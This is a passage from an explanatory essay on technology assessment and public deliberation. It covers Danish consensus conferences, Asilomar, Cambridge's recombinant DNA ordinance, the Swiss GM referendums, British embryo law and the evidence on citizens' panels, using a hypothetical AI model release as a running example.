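The lay panel has the final say on the report, but professionals influence much of what the panel hears. According to Blok, a planning committee of six to eight experts approves the background paper, often written by a science journalist, and suggests the speakers. If the committee overlooks a school of thought, the panel may never hear of it.

Blok studied a May 2003 conference on environmental economics. The field includes methods of putting a price on things such as clean water, so that officials can compare their value with the cost of protecting them. Economists had to justify to a lay panel assumptions they normally take for granted, while other experts attacked those assumptions. The economists did not defend themselves very successfully, largely, Blok thinks, because they failed to reflect on the values built into their methods.

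He suggests that such an event is as much an "expert dissent conference" as a consensus conference. Lay people do not need the economists' training, because rival experts expose the hidden assumptions. But the panel then depends on the organisers to invite those rivals. At a conference on the AI model, a panel that heard only from computer scientists might never learn to ask how those scientists had graded the doubtful answers in their safety tests.

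Blok attended the public sessions, read the documents and interviewed the project's coordinator. But the panel deliberated in private and nobody kept a record, so he had to infer from its report which experts it had believed. The case was unusual because its subject was itself a kind of expertise, which made the experts' assumptions easier to challenge than they would be in a dispute about a vaccine or a crop.

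### Must the public agree?

Politicians in other countries hoped that public discussion would calm disputes over technology. Horst and Irwin noticed that official documents often described public doubt as a problem that dialogue would solve, without explaining how talking would produce agreement. In 2004, for example, two leading British scientific institutions recommended early public debate on nanotechnology, before "deeply entrenched or polarized positions appear". But people who learn more about a technology may just as easily find new reasons to oppose it.

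Horst and Irwin trace the Danish faith in agreement partly to N. F. S. Grundtvig, a nineteenth-century priest and politician who thought ordinary people understood the common good better than scholars did. He promoted schools where they could discuss the life of the nation. Danes who shared this ideal could regard a lay panel as speaking for the whole community. In a country without that tradition, people may not see a panel of 14 strangers that way.

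Horst and Irwin argue that the conferences matter partly because they express this national ideal, so they should not be judged only by their effect on policy. This reasonably explains why Danes valued the conferences, but it is a weak reason to spend public money on advice, especially if the participants expect parliament to act on it.

In *"Opening Up" and "Closing Down"* (2008), Andy Stirling, a British scholar of technology policy, distinguishes two ways of advising decision-makers. Assessors close a question down when they make a single recommendation, and open it up when they set out several reasonable courses of action, with the assumptions and values that would favour each. Stirling argues that both expert studies and public participation exercises can do either.

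A panel that closed down the question of the AI model might simply recommend releasing it to a few hundred users. One that opened it up might report that a full release makes sense if hospitals can repair their computers within a week, but that people who put patients first would prefer a delay if repairs take months. Legislators could then see which facts to check and which value judgement they were making.

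OTA listed options without recommending one, though its lists were limited to what its staff had thought of. A consensus conference pushes its panel towards a shared recommendation, although the report can record disagreements. Listing options is more honest when people disagree for good reasons, but it makes the advice easier to ignore, because a minister can nearly always find an option that suits the government. A minister who rejects a single recommendation at least has to say so.

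### The Board loses its public money

The same Danish suspicion of elites that favoured lay panels also threatened the Board. In his 2002 New Year's speech, Prime Minister Anders Fogh Rasmussen attacked a "tyranny of experts" and promised to close some official committees. The government's list originally included the Board, even though it existed partly to help lay people question experts. The Board survived, but with less money, and when Horst and Irwin wrote, it had held no consensus conference since 2005 and had no plans for another.

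The state ended the Board's grant in its 2012 budget, and the Board became an independent non-profit foundation that depends on money from individual projects. It can still organise public consultations if a client pays for them, but parliament no longer has a publicly funded body whose job is to bring it the views of lay panels.

OTA relied on experts and the Board was famous for consulting the public, but they lost their funding for similar reasons. Both depended for their budgets on politicians who could do without their advice.

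### Assessment while the design can still change

Even a good report may arrive after a company has settled on a design. Dutch researchers, including Arie Rip and Johan Schot, developed constructive technology assessment from the 1980s onwards to avoid this. The method brings designers together with users, regulators and others whom the product might affect, often in workshops to discuss possible futures. The designers can then change the product while it is still easy to do so, which partly answers Collingridge's dilemma.

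David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz proposed a related method, real-time technology assessment, in 2002. Social scientists work alongside a research programme from early on. They study how similar technologies turned out, track the research and what the public thinks of it, and discuss possible effects with the researchers as the work continues. The assessment is never finished, because both the technology and public opinion of it keep changing.

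If the AI company worked this way, it might learn from the hospital's technicians that repairs take six months. It could then give hospitals early access to the model, so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems before criminals could use the model.

Both methods work only if the developer cooperates. A company may welcome advice on how to improve its product but end the meetings when people ask whether it should build the product at all. Outsiders who spend years working with a research team may also become reluctant to criticise it. These methods are better at improving a technology than at stopping one, so they cannot replace a regulator with the power to refuse approval.

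### World Wide Views

The Danish Board also tried to consult people in many countries at once. On 26 September 2009, about 4,000 people in 38 countries took part in World Wide Views on Global Warming, ahead of that December's climate summit in Copenhagen. Each country's organisers aimed to gather about 100 people from varied backgrounds. Everyone received the same information, discussed it in small groups and voted on the same questions. In November, ambassadors from several countries, including China and India, discussed the results in the Danish parliament.

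Participants overwhelmingly wanted an urgent international agreement, but the summit ended without a binding one. The organisers used the method again for biodiversity in 2012 and for climate and energy in 2015, when some 10,000 people in 76 countries took part.

Identical questions made it possible to compare countries, but participants could not write their own, as the Danish panel had. They also had only one day, while the Danish panel had two weekends and a four-day conference. Many people took part in total, but few in each country. Sclove mentions 78 participants at the event in Boston, who could hardly represent the city, let alone the United States.

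### Assessments of AI

The French organisation Missions Publiques, which had helped to run World Wide Views, used a similar format in 2020 for discussions in dozens of countries about the future of the internet, including how to govern AI. But most official technology assessment of AI still relies on experts. GAO, for example, consulted specialists from government, universities, companies and non-profits to develop a framework for comparing countries' AI capabilities.

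In September 2025 GAO's science team published a short briefing on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In May 2026 it began a full assessment of AI and computer security. The assessment appears in the European parliamentary offices' shared database, in EPTA's entry *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity*. The team is examining how AI has changed what attackers can do, how defenders can use AI, what makes it difficult for them to do so, and which policies might help.

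A legislature would need to answer much the same questions before setting rules for the AI model. None of them covers how much danger the hospital's patients should accept in return for better software, which is the kind of question the Danish Board would have put to a lay panel.

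## How have societies decided about genetic engineering?

Technology assessors and lay panels give advice, but somebody else makes the decision. The deciders in genetic engineering, the alteration of an organism's genes in the laboratory, have included a meeting of scientists, a city council, a national electorate, a parliament and, in one case, a single researcher working largely in secret. Some of their decisions have lasted for decades, while others failed within a few years.

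### Scientists: the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, making what they called recombinant DNA. According to *Trust in Science*, they worried most about experiments with genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and with sequences from viruses that can cause cancer. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called for a pause in some of this work. In February 1975 about 140 researchers met at Asilomar, California, to decide whether to end the pause.

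They agreed that most experiments should go ahead, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* describes four levels:

| Estimated risk | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from microbes that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
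| Low | New combinations that probably make the organism no more dangerous | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates fine droplets |
| Moderate | Work that might produce a harmful organism | Gloves, air pressure that keeps air flowing inwards, weakened bacteria |
| High | Work that might produce a severe threat to staff or the public | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of all air and waste |

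The weakened bacteria could barely survive outside the laboratory, so a spill would do little harm. The participants postponed the riskiest experiments, such as copying the DNA of highly dangerous pathogens. They admitted that their first estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive", and expected to change the precautions as they learned more.

The meeting could not enforce anything. But the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, based its 1976 guidelines largely on the discussions there. Researchers who wanted NIH funding had to follow the guidelines, while privately funded companies did not.

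The participants at Asilomar dealt only with safety. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign site GMWatch (2025), said the meeting focused "on the means, not the ends", and excluded human genetic engineering and deliberate misuse. The scientists knew about the wider social and ethical questions, which an earlier meeting there had discussed, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. The narrow agenda probably made it easier to agree, but it left out matters that soon became important. The biologist and historian Matthew Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, notes that members of the Soviet delegation were involved in a secret biological weapons programme their country had recently begun. A few weeks before the meeting, its organiser, Paul Berg, had learned to his horror that two Californian universities were patenting a key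 technique. Cobb thinks if the news had come out, people would have seen the scientists' rules as a way to get rich.

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents returned to Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 meeting. They included social scientists, campaigners and members of Indigenous peoples, and could not have agreed on a single statement. Instead they drafted "entreaties", and the organisers published the 27 that at least 10 per cent of participants had endorsed, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. An entreaty may therefore represent only about 30 people. One condemned biological weapons, a subject missing from the 1975 meeting. But Cobb reports that the participants did not debate editing human embryos or experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

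Some observers judged the original meeting harshly. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that self-regulation won scientists the public's acquiescence at first but eventually produced "reactive distrust". Events in towns around Boston, when the research reached them, give this argument some support.

### A city: Cambridge, Massachusetts

In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA work at P3, the second-highest of the NIH's four levels of physical containment. Some Harvard biologists objected, and the mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, read about the dispute in a local newspaper. He had long enjoyed fighting Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking.

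*Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) explains how Vellucci turned a question about research policy into one about public health. People in Cambridge lived close to the laboratories and shared sewers with them, and Massachusetts cities had broad powers to stop anything that might make residents ill. After two crowded hearings, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month pause in the riskier experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the pause by three months.

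The council also asked for a review board. James Sullivan, the city manager, explained in a letter how he chose its members (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a board of scientists because it would be hard to find any who had not already taken sides. He instead appointed residents, including a nun from a Catholic hospital, a structural engineer, a nurse, a former mayor and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. Sullivan picked the members himself, whereas most citizens' panels are chosen by lot.

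None of the board's members had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day (2026). They met twice a week for about four months and heard both sides, much as a jury would. They recommended letting the work proceed under the NIH guidelines with extra safeguards. The Harvard Crimson reported that George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised the board.

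The council adopted the recommendations in February 1977 as the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). All P3 experiments had to use weakened bacteria, and the city banned anything riskier. Laboratories had to test the organisms they made for resistance to common antibiotics, and try to check whether any were living in their workers' intestines. Each institution's safety committee needed a member from the community, and a permanent committee would inspect the work. The city could fine offenders $200 a day and close their laboratories.

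Joseph Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci first proposed a complete ban. When the ban failed, he joined a unanimous vote for the ordinance but filed an affidavit recording his opposition to it.

The board considered only health. Its members thought the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering lay outside their task, so their focus was almost as narrow as that of the scientists at Asilomar. But they did not worry that Harvard might lose grants or staff, and they set stricter rules than the NIH had.

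### How companies came to want the rules

The Cambridge rules almost disappeared. In 1978 the council accidentally repealed the ordinance while passing another one, and by 1979 the permanent committee had lost too many members to function. Nobody seems to have minded until 1980, when the biotechnology company Biogen asked to open a laboratory in the city. Biogen then helped to revive and extend the rules.

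Biogen wanted to be near Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and neighbouring towns were less predictable. In an internal document that Scheffler quotes, an executive preferred Cambridge because the battle "has been fought" there. Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but refused to reapply for its permit every year, because the city could then have shut down an expensive plant at any renewal.

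Another company, the Genetics Institute, first tried to set up in places without rules. In Somerville, next to Cambridge, about 200 residents came to a meeting about its plans. One of its founders said he would happily swallow anything the laboratory made. An alderman reminded the scientists that they themselves had been frightened five years earlier, and asked, "how do you think it feels to people in Somerville?" The company gave up on Somerville, met hundreds of worried residents in Boston, and moved to Cambridge in 1982.

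The alderman's question partly supports Hurlbut. Residents had heard that scientists were alarmed and later that they no longer were, but had taken no part in the discussions that changed the scientists' minds. Still, some of the distrust came from the scientists' honesty. Bob Neer, who later helped write the rules for companies, told Cambridge Day that people had taken the voluntary pause as an admission of guilt.

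By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had rules on recombinant DNA, and 130 companies now hold permits in Cambridge. This is evidence that strict local rules can exist alongside a successful industry, but not that the rules created it. Companies also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and the industry grew rapidly in California, where several firms chose towns with looser rules.

### Voters: the Swiss referendums

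Swiss citizens can force a national vote on a change to the constitution by collecting 100,000 signatures. They have used this power twice on genetic engineering outside human medicine, with opposite results.

| | June 1998 | November 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Ban genetically modified (GM) animals, the release of any GM organism, and patents on GM plants and animals | Keep GM crops and animals out of Swiss farming for five years |
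| Votes in favour | 33.3% | 55.7%, with a majority in every canton |
| French-speaking regions | 19% in favour | Above-average support, up to 75.9% in Jura |
| What followed | Stricter legislation | A moratorium, which parliament has extended to the end of 2030 |

Swiss voters rejected the 1998 proposal, which would have restricted medical research as well as farming. Brigitte Menzi's *Gen-Schutz-Initianten verlieren einen Abstimmungskampf der Superlative* (2010) reports that many voters who distrusted the technology still voted no because they hoped for new cures. Only 56 per cent of voters supported genetic engineering in principle. Opponents of the proposal had called it a "gene ban" throughout the most expensive referendum campaign Switzerland had seen. Clinica's *Swiss reject genetic protection bill* gives two press estimates of what the drug companies Roche and Novartis spent, SFr35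 million and SFr8 million.

The losing side still got some regulation. During the campaign, parliament had supported a motion for permits, labelling, legal liability and an ethics commission, and it later passed a separate gene technology law. It rejected several attempts to include a moratorium in that law, so farmers, environmentalists and consumer groups launched the second initiative.

The new proposal covered only farming and only five years. The federal government opposed it, and the lower house of parliament rejected it on its president's casting vote. Menzi's *Denkpause bei Gentechprodukten* (2010) reports that many yes voters did not oppose the technology for ever, but wanted to wait until researchers knew more. Within seven years, support in the French-speaking regions rose from the lowest in the country to among the highest. A change of opinion may explain part of that rise, but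 the narrower proposal probably mattered too.

Many voters misunderstood what they were deciding. In a survey after the vote, 68 per cent thought the proposal was a general ban on GM products. Thirteen per cent of no voters had meant to reject genetic engineering and should have voted yes. If nobody made the opposite mistake, correcting this would have raised the yes vote from 55.7 to about 61.5 per cent (55.7 + 0.13 × 44.3). The errors therefore did not change the result, though they could have in a closer vote.

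Parliament has extended the five-year pause several times, most recently in June 2025, according to the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*. The lower house approved the latest extension by 153 votes to 42, Swissinfo reported. Researchers may still run field trials, and shops may sell approved GM food.

The pause now also affects newer methods that change a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. An essay on the law website Verfassungsblog (2026) argues that the European Union's older rules treated such plants more strictly than their risks justified, while exempting plants that breeders had altered with radiation. The Swiss industry association scienceindustries, which wants Switzerland to loosen its rules too, reports in *Following the adoption of EU rules on new breeding methods* (2026) that the European Union has since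 adopted looser rules and that England passed its own law in 2023. The Swiss government has drafted a separate law for these plants. Voters in 2005 asked for time to learn more, and it is hard to tell from the repeated extensions whether politicians are still learning or avoiding the decision.

### A national debate: "GM Nation?"

Britain's government faced angry protests over GM crops in the late 1990s, soon after the scandal over "mad cow" disease in beef. An official advisory commission recommended a wide public debate, and the government held one, called "GM Nation?", in the summer of 2003. Ministers promised only to take public opinion into account "as far as possible".

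Les Levidow (2009), in *Democratizing Agri-Biotechnology*, describes a three-part exercise. Scientists reviewed the evidence on safety, officials studied the costs and benefits, and the public discussed the subject at several hundred open meetings, which drew over 20,000 people. Most who spoke were sceptical or hostile. The biotechnology industry complained that activists had hijacked the meetings.

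The organisers had expected this problem, so they also held closed discussion groups as a check. They screened out people who were active in the dispute, expecting the remaining participants to be more typical of the public. Levidow objects that this treated ignorance as a qualification, since anyone who had taken an interest in the subject no longer counted as an ordinary citizen. The organisers also removed the names of sources from the groups' reading material. Participants therefore could not tell whether a claim came from a seed company or an environmental group, which is one of the main ways people judge claims.

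Members of the closed groups began less hostile than the people at the open meetings, but they grew more worried about the risks as they learned more, even though they also saw more possible benefits. Tom Horlick-Jones and other researchers who formally evaluated the debate found, using a separate survey, that the wider public was more undecided than the people at the open meetings. The meetings therefore exaggerated the strength of the opposition, but activists had not invented it. The researchers also criticised the debate's short timetable and small budget.

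In March 2004 the government approved one variety of GM maize in principle, with conditions. Its owner, Bayer, gave up its plans for the crop a few weeks later because it thought the conditions made it unprofitable. Farm trials had also shown that the herbicides used with two other GM crops harmed wildlife, and supermarkets did not want GM food. The public debate may have strengthened all these pressures, but nobody can say how much.

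### A regulator and a parliament: British embryo research

After the first birth from *in vitro* fertilisation (IVF) in 1978, the British government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock what the law should allow people to do with human embryos. Its members included doctors, lawyers, social workers and a theologian. In 1984 the committee recommended a licensing authority with strong lay membership and a 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory.

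The committee chose 14 days because a line of cells called the primitive streak appears at about that time. The body's structure begins to form then, and an embryo rarely splits into twins afterward. Biological evidence could not establish that an embryo began to matter morally at that point. Warnock wanted a limit that people could understand and inspectors could enforce. A minority of her committee opposed embryo research altogether.

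In 1985, after the report came out, a bill to ban embryo research passed an early vote in the House of Commons by 238 to 66, but it ran out of time. In 1990, after five more years of argument, members voted 364 to 193 to allow research, and the law passed that year included the 14-day limit. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) began licensing clinics and laboratories in 1991.

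The HFEA later had to deal with mitochondrial donation. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, have their own DNA. Children inherit it from their mothers, and faults in it can cause fatal disease. To avoid this, doctors move the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. About 0.1 per cent of the child's DNA then comes from the donor, and a daughter can pass it on.

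A 2008 law allowed ministers to permit the technique if parliament agreed. Expert panels reviewed its safety several times, and in 2012 the HFEA consulted the public through workshops, a survey, open meetings and a questionnaire. People recruited for the workshops and survey generally supported the technique. When the health department later invited written comments on its draft rules, most replies were hostile. As with GM crops, people who chose to take part were more opposed than those the organisers recruited.

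In February 2015 the UK House of Commons voted 382 to 128 to allow mitochondrial donation, and the House of Lords approved it by 280 to 48. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority still decides on each patient separately. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported that eight children had been born using the technique. They appeared healthy, but eight young children are too few to establish its long-term safety.

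### One scientist: He Jiankui

In 2015 scientists at an international summit in Washington agreed that it would be irresponsible to make babies from edited embryos until the method was safe and there was "broad societal consensus" in favour. Nobody had the job of enforcing this or deciding when a consensus existed.

Three years later He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene that helps HIV enter cells. The twins' father had the virus, but clinics could already prevent him from passing it on by washing his sperm, so the girls had little to gain. The edits did not match the natural mutation that protects some people, and their effects were uncertain. A few American scientists had known about his plans, but none raised the alarm publicly.

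Like the landowner who released rabbits in Australia, He Jiankui was an optimist who acted while nearly everyone else held back. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019 for practising medicine illegally, and China has since made it a crime to implant edited human embryos. The World Health Organization set up an expert committee, which in 2021 recommended international registers of research and ways to report unsafe work. None of these responses could undo the births, and the organization cannot punish a clinic that ignores its advice.

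### Who is deciding now

**Heritable genome editing.** Cobb notes that most countries ban changing an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants would inherit. The organisers of a third summit, in 2023, called it unacceptable for now. In the United States, Congress has used its annual spending laws since 2015 to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to try it. This restriction is effective but easy to overlook, and lawmakers have hardly debated it.

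In 2022, organisers in Britain convened a citizens' jury of people with personal or family experience of genetic conditions. According to PET, a British fertility and genetics charity, the question was whether there were any circumstances in which the government should consider changing the law to allow embryo editing for serious conditions. Most jurors said yes. They knew what such diseases are like, but they were not a cross-section of the public, and someone could answer yes to this cautious question while opposing any particular use. The jury was advisory, and the ban remained.

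**Dangerous pathogen research.** In 2011 two laboratories altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers then paused such work for about a year. In 2014 the US government stopped funding some experiments that could make flu and certain other viruses more dangerous. It resumed funding in 2017 with extra reviews, and wrote a broader policy in 2024. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered another pause in funding for the most dangerous work and asked officials to replace the 2024 policy.

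Officials and their expert advisers made these decisions. The public could send comments or attend advisory meetings but had no vote. Like the NIH guidelines of 1976, rules that depend on federal money do not automatically cover private laboratories.

Restraint by one group of researchers may also be easy to undo. According to Rice University, the developers of Evo 2, an AI model that learned from genetic sequences and can write new ones, left viruses that infect people out of its training data. Within a month of the model's publication, a user had added that data and put the new version online.

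**Mirror life.** Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or right glove. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses that attack bacteria probably could not infect it. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* and asked researchers not to make such an organism unless new evidence showed it was safe. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell.

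Scientists have called for restraint in their own field over mirror bacteria, as they did over recombinant DNA. They did so much earlier this time, when they thought a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away. No company yet depends on making one, and Collingridge thought a technology was easiest to control at this stage. But the public has had little part in the discussion, and the scientists' request would not bind a laboratory that disagreed. An interviewee told Michigan Public (2025) that a meeting like the first Asilomar is hard to imagine now that so many people have access to the tools.

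### Did the public get to choose the technology?

Levidow thinks official public participation exercises on GM crops helped people hold governments to account for how strictly they regulated the crops, but not for the decision to promote them. Organisers treated the crops as progress and invited the public to discuss how to make them safe.

His clearest example is a German study of 1991–92 on crops that tolerate weedkillers. About 50 people took part, including regulators, farmers' associations, and supporters and opponents of the crops. Environmental groups wanted to compare the crops with other ways of controlling weeds, but the organisers refused and assessed only the crops. Critics had to prove that the crops were dangerous, but supporters did not have to prove that they were beneficial, because German law did not require a benefit.

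The environmental groups withdrew before the end, complaining among other things about the long expert reports they had to read unpaid. One of their experts said he had never imagined that people could destroy participation "by throwing paper on top of people". The organiser, Wolfgang van den Daele, replied that groups which claim scientific support for their views must accept the judgement of science on the facts. Levidow's *Democratising Agri-Biotechnology* (2009), the longer version of his article, reports that van den Daele later described the study as a kind of science court, while some participants had expected something more like a parliament.

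Van den Daele was right that nobody should overrule evidence on weeds by walking out. But the groups reasonably objected to the choice of question. A farmer has to choose between a GM crop, other weedkillers and mechanical weeding, and even an accurate report on the GM crop alone does not show which is best.

In France, a parliamentary office oversaw a citizens' panel on genetically modified crops in 1998 and chose all the experts, who were all scientists. The panel asked for labelling, public research on ecological risks, and a seat for citizens on the scientific advisory committee. Some members wanted a moratorium until these were in place. The government soon announced stricter regulation along similar lines. But the parliamentary office recommended keeping the citizens' body separate from the scientific committee, and its president presented his own conclusions as a response to the public's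 fears. This fits Levidow's argument, since the panel influenced how France regulated the crops but not who controlled the scientific advice.

Other cases fit Levidow's argument less well. Denmark's parliament kept GM animals out of a research programme after its 1987 conference, which was a choice about innovation, though the country was already cautious. Swiss voters went further and stopped a technology that their government wanted to allow. Levidow could answer that the government had opposed that vote, and he expects more from campaigns that the state neither sponsors nor welcomes.

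Mitochondrial donation is a stronger counterexample. The state organised the consultation, and the question was whether to allow the technique at all. Opponents could argue for alternatives, such as using a donor's whole egg or adopting a child, and parliament was free to reject the technique. Cambridge falls in between. The city asked its board only about health, but the council voted on a complete ban and prohibited the riskiest experiments.

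The pattern Levidow found is real in exercises on farming, but it does not hold for official participation in general. His cases come from one industry that European governments were keen to promote. An official exercise can include the option of refusing a technology when the organisers have not already settled on it. Levidow advises holding the exercise when the government is about to decide, and comparing the technology with alternatives. Both steps would have improved the German study and "GM Nation?".

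### Which decisions lasted

The decisions that lasted were usually ones that someone could enforce. The NIH could withhold grants, Cambridge could close a laboratory, and the HFEA could refuse a licence. The scientists who met in Washington in 2015 could only express disapproval, and He Jiankui later created gene-edited babies despite it.

It also helped when people could change the details without reopening the whole dispute. The Asilomar participants expected to adjust their precautions, and Cambridge added rules for large-scale production in 1981. The HFEA can consider each family separately because parliament has already decided the general question. Even the Swiss moratorium has an expiry date, which has made renewing it easier than passing a permanent ban would have been.

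Rules last longer when the people who must obey them also benefit. Cambridge's committee had been inactive until Biogen needed it, and British clinics gained legal protection for work that parliament had once nearly banned. Support for the Swiss moratorium came instead from the farmers who had campaigned for it.

A mistaken rule can last because powerful groups like it. The power to enforce a rule did not always make it last. American officials could enforce their policies on dangerous pathogen research because they controlled its funding, but those policies changed repeatedly between 2014 and 2025. Congress had not voted on them, so each new administration could replace them. Britain's 14-day limit was no more scientific than the American policies, but changing it would have required another act of parliament, and it stood for more than three decades.

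## Do citizens' panels judge well, and does anyone follow them?

During the disputes over genetic engineering, nobody could tell how much a citizens' panel had changed its members' minds or the government's policy. Researchers have since compared panel members with control groups and tracked what happened to their proposals. Most of this work is about taxes, immigration and climate change, so it is only indirect evidence of how a panel would handle the AI model.

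### What members learn

In 2024 the Austrian heiress Marlene Engelhorn asked 50 residents to discuss the distribution of wealth and give away €25 million of her money. They met over six weekends. *The Good Council* (Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues, 2025) compared them with people who had volunteered but not been selected, so both groups had wanted to take part. Afterwards, just over 40 per cent of members correctly estimated how much of Austria's wealth the richest 1 per cent own, compared with about 15 per cent of the other volunteers. Members were still better informed eight months later.

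The answer counted as correct was 40 to 49 per cent, but the study also cites an international estimate of about 30 per cent. Some of the apparent learning may therefore be trust in the experts who spoke to the panel.

Members also came to agree on details. By the end, 87 per cent favoured a wealth tax that exempts the first €1 million, a design that had appeared on the panel's website. Overall support for taxing wealth hardly changed, because nearly all the volunteers already supported it. Members did not become more confident in their political abilities. Only about 40 of the 50 completed the main survey, so these figures are rough.

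A larger experiment, "America in One Room", tested whether discussion brings opponents together. It was a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin that surveys people before and after they discuss an issue and does not ask them for a joint report. In September 2019, 523 American voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing 47 proposals in mixed groups of about 13 and questioning experts with opposing views. A control group of 844 only answered the questionnaires.

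The average views of Republicans and Democrats moved closer together during the discussions on 20 of the 26 proposals that most divided them, according to Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* For example, Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 per cent. Democratic support also fell, but by less. The control group's views hardly changed. There were good reasons to expect the discussions to push the parties further apart, since people tend to look for flaws only in the other side's arguments, and like-minded groups push each other towards extremes.

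Participants moved closer together, but this does not show that they were right. Ten months later, their views on policy had largely returned to where they started. Yet in a survey shortly before the 2020 election, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, compared with 4 points in the control group. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, attribute the difference to greater political engagement. The effect is surprisingly large for one weekend. People willing to travel to Dallas may also differ from people who only fill in questionnaires, a problem that the Austrian comparison avoided.

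Fishkin and colleagues argue that a government seeking advice need not worry if panel members later return to their earlier opinions, because it wants to know what they think while the arguments are fresh in their minds. This is reasonable, but the members may no longer support their advice by the time parliament votes on it.

### Would a second panel agree?

A government would have little reason to follow a panel whose answer depended mainly on who happened to be on it. Fishkin's standard is that a panel should decide roughly as the whole population would if everyone deliberated. *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (2025), a theoretical study of how large a panel must be to meet this standard, notes that the required size depends on the decision.

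Suppose that 60 per cent of the population would want to delay the AI model's release after deliberating. A random panel of 15 would have a majority for delay about 79 per cent of the time, so two panels of that size would agree only about two-thirds of the time. Two panels of 101 would agree about 96 per cent of the time. But if the population would split 52 to 48, even the larger panels would agree only about 55 per cent of the time. A narrow majority on one panel is therefore weak evidence of what another panel would decide.

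This calculation covers only chance in who is selected, not the effect of a persuasive member or a one-sided choice of experts, which only repeated panels could reveal. The evidence from repeated panels is encouraging but limited. The three consensus conferences on genetically modified food in 1999 all asked for better labelling. Between 1996 and 1998, eight Texas electricity companies held deliberative polls of their customers, and willingness to pay more for renewable energy rose in each. But the Texas polls used similar materials and methods, so they could have shared a bias.

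### Who accepts the invitation

Most people invited to join a citizens' panel turn the invitation down, so the panels are not random samples. Germann reports in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* (2025) that 3 per cent of those invited to a Belgian panel agreed to come, as did 7 per cent in British Columbia and 8 per cent in the Netherlands. Some of those the organisers then chose never turned up.

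Organisers usually invite a large random sample of people, then draw the panel by lot from those who volunteer, subject to quotas. According to *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026), a survey of research on voting and sortition, a panel without quotas would probably be too old and too highly educated. Lisbon's citizens' assembly had no quotas, and *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* found that its members were more likely to have white-collar jobs and more formal education.

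Quotas for age and sex do not correct a difference in opinion. Suppose that half of a town's residents are worried about the AI model and half are not, with no difference between women and men. The organisers invite 10,000 people. Worried people are three times as likely to accept:

| Group | Invited | Accept | Volunteers | Places on a panel of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried women | 2,500 | 9% | 225 | 15 |
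| Unworried women | 2,500 | 3% | 75 | 5 |
| Worried men | 2,500 | 9% | 225 | 15 |
| Unworried men | 2,500 | 3% | 75 | 5 |

The panel has 20 women and 20 men, and the organisers could match the town's age groups too. But 30 of its 40 members are worried, compared with half the town. The low response rate makes this imbalance much larger. If 63 per cent of worried people and 57 per cent of the others had accepted, the gap would still be six percentage points, but only 21 of the 40 members would be worried.

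Similarly, the Austrian panel closely matched the population on 35 characteristics, but Disslbacher and colleagues found that the volunteers were more politically active than other Austrians and more in favour of redistribution. Many opponents of wealth taxes had presumably ignored the invitation letter.

Organisers can ask volunteers for their opinions and set quotas for those as well. Germann recommends this but notes that few do it. Organisers can also make it easier to attend. The Austrian panel paid each member €1,200 per weekend, or €360,000 if everyone attended all six, and provided childcare and interpreters. About 14 per cent of the people it invited volunteered, although the chance to give away €25 million may have attracted some of them.

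### What France did with 149 proposals

The French Citizens' Convention for Climate is the best-documented test of whether a government follows a panel's advice. Carnegie Endowment (2020) describes it as President Emmanuel Macron's response to the "yellow vest" protests, which had begun over a planned rise in carbon tax. The convention's 150 members, chosen by lot, met in seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020 to find fair ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030. The initial budget was about €5.4 million, or €36,000 per member.

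The members approved 149 proposals. Macron rejected three, including a lower speed limit on motorways, and promised to pass on the other 146 "without filter". People have disagreed since about whether he kept that promise.

By the end of 2020, the government had listed many of the proposals as partly or fully carried out. The campaign group Réseau Action Climat replied that about 30 of them fell far short of what the members had asked for (CDURABLE.info, 2020). Its *Récapitulatif des 12 mesures de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* lists 12 measures that the group said should have been in the 2021 budget but were not.

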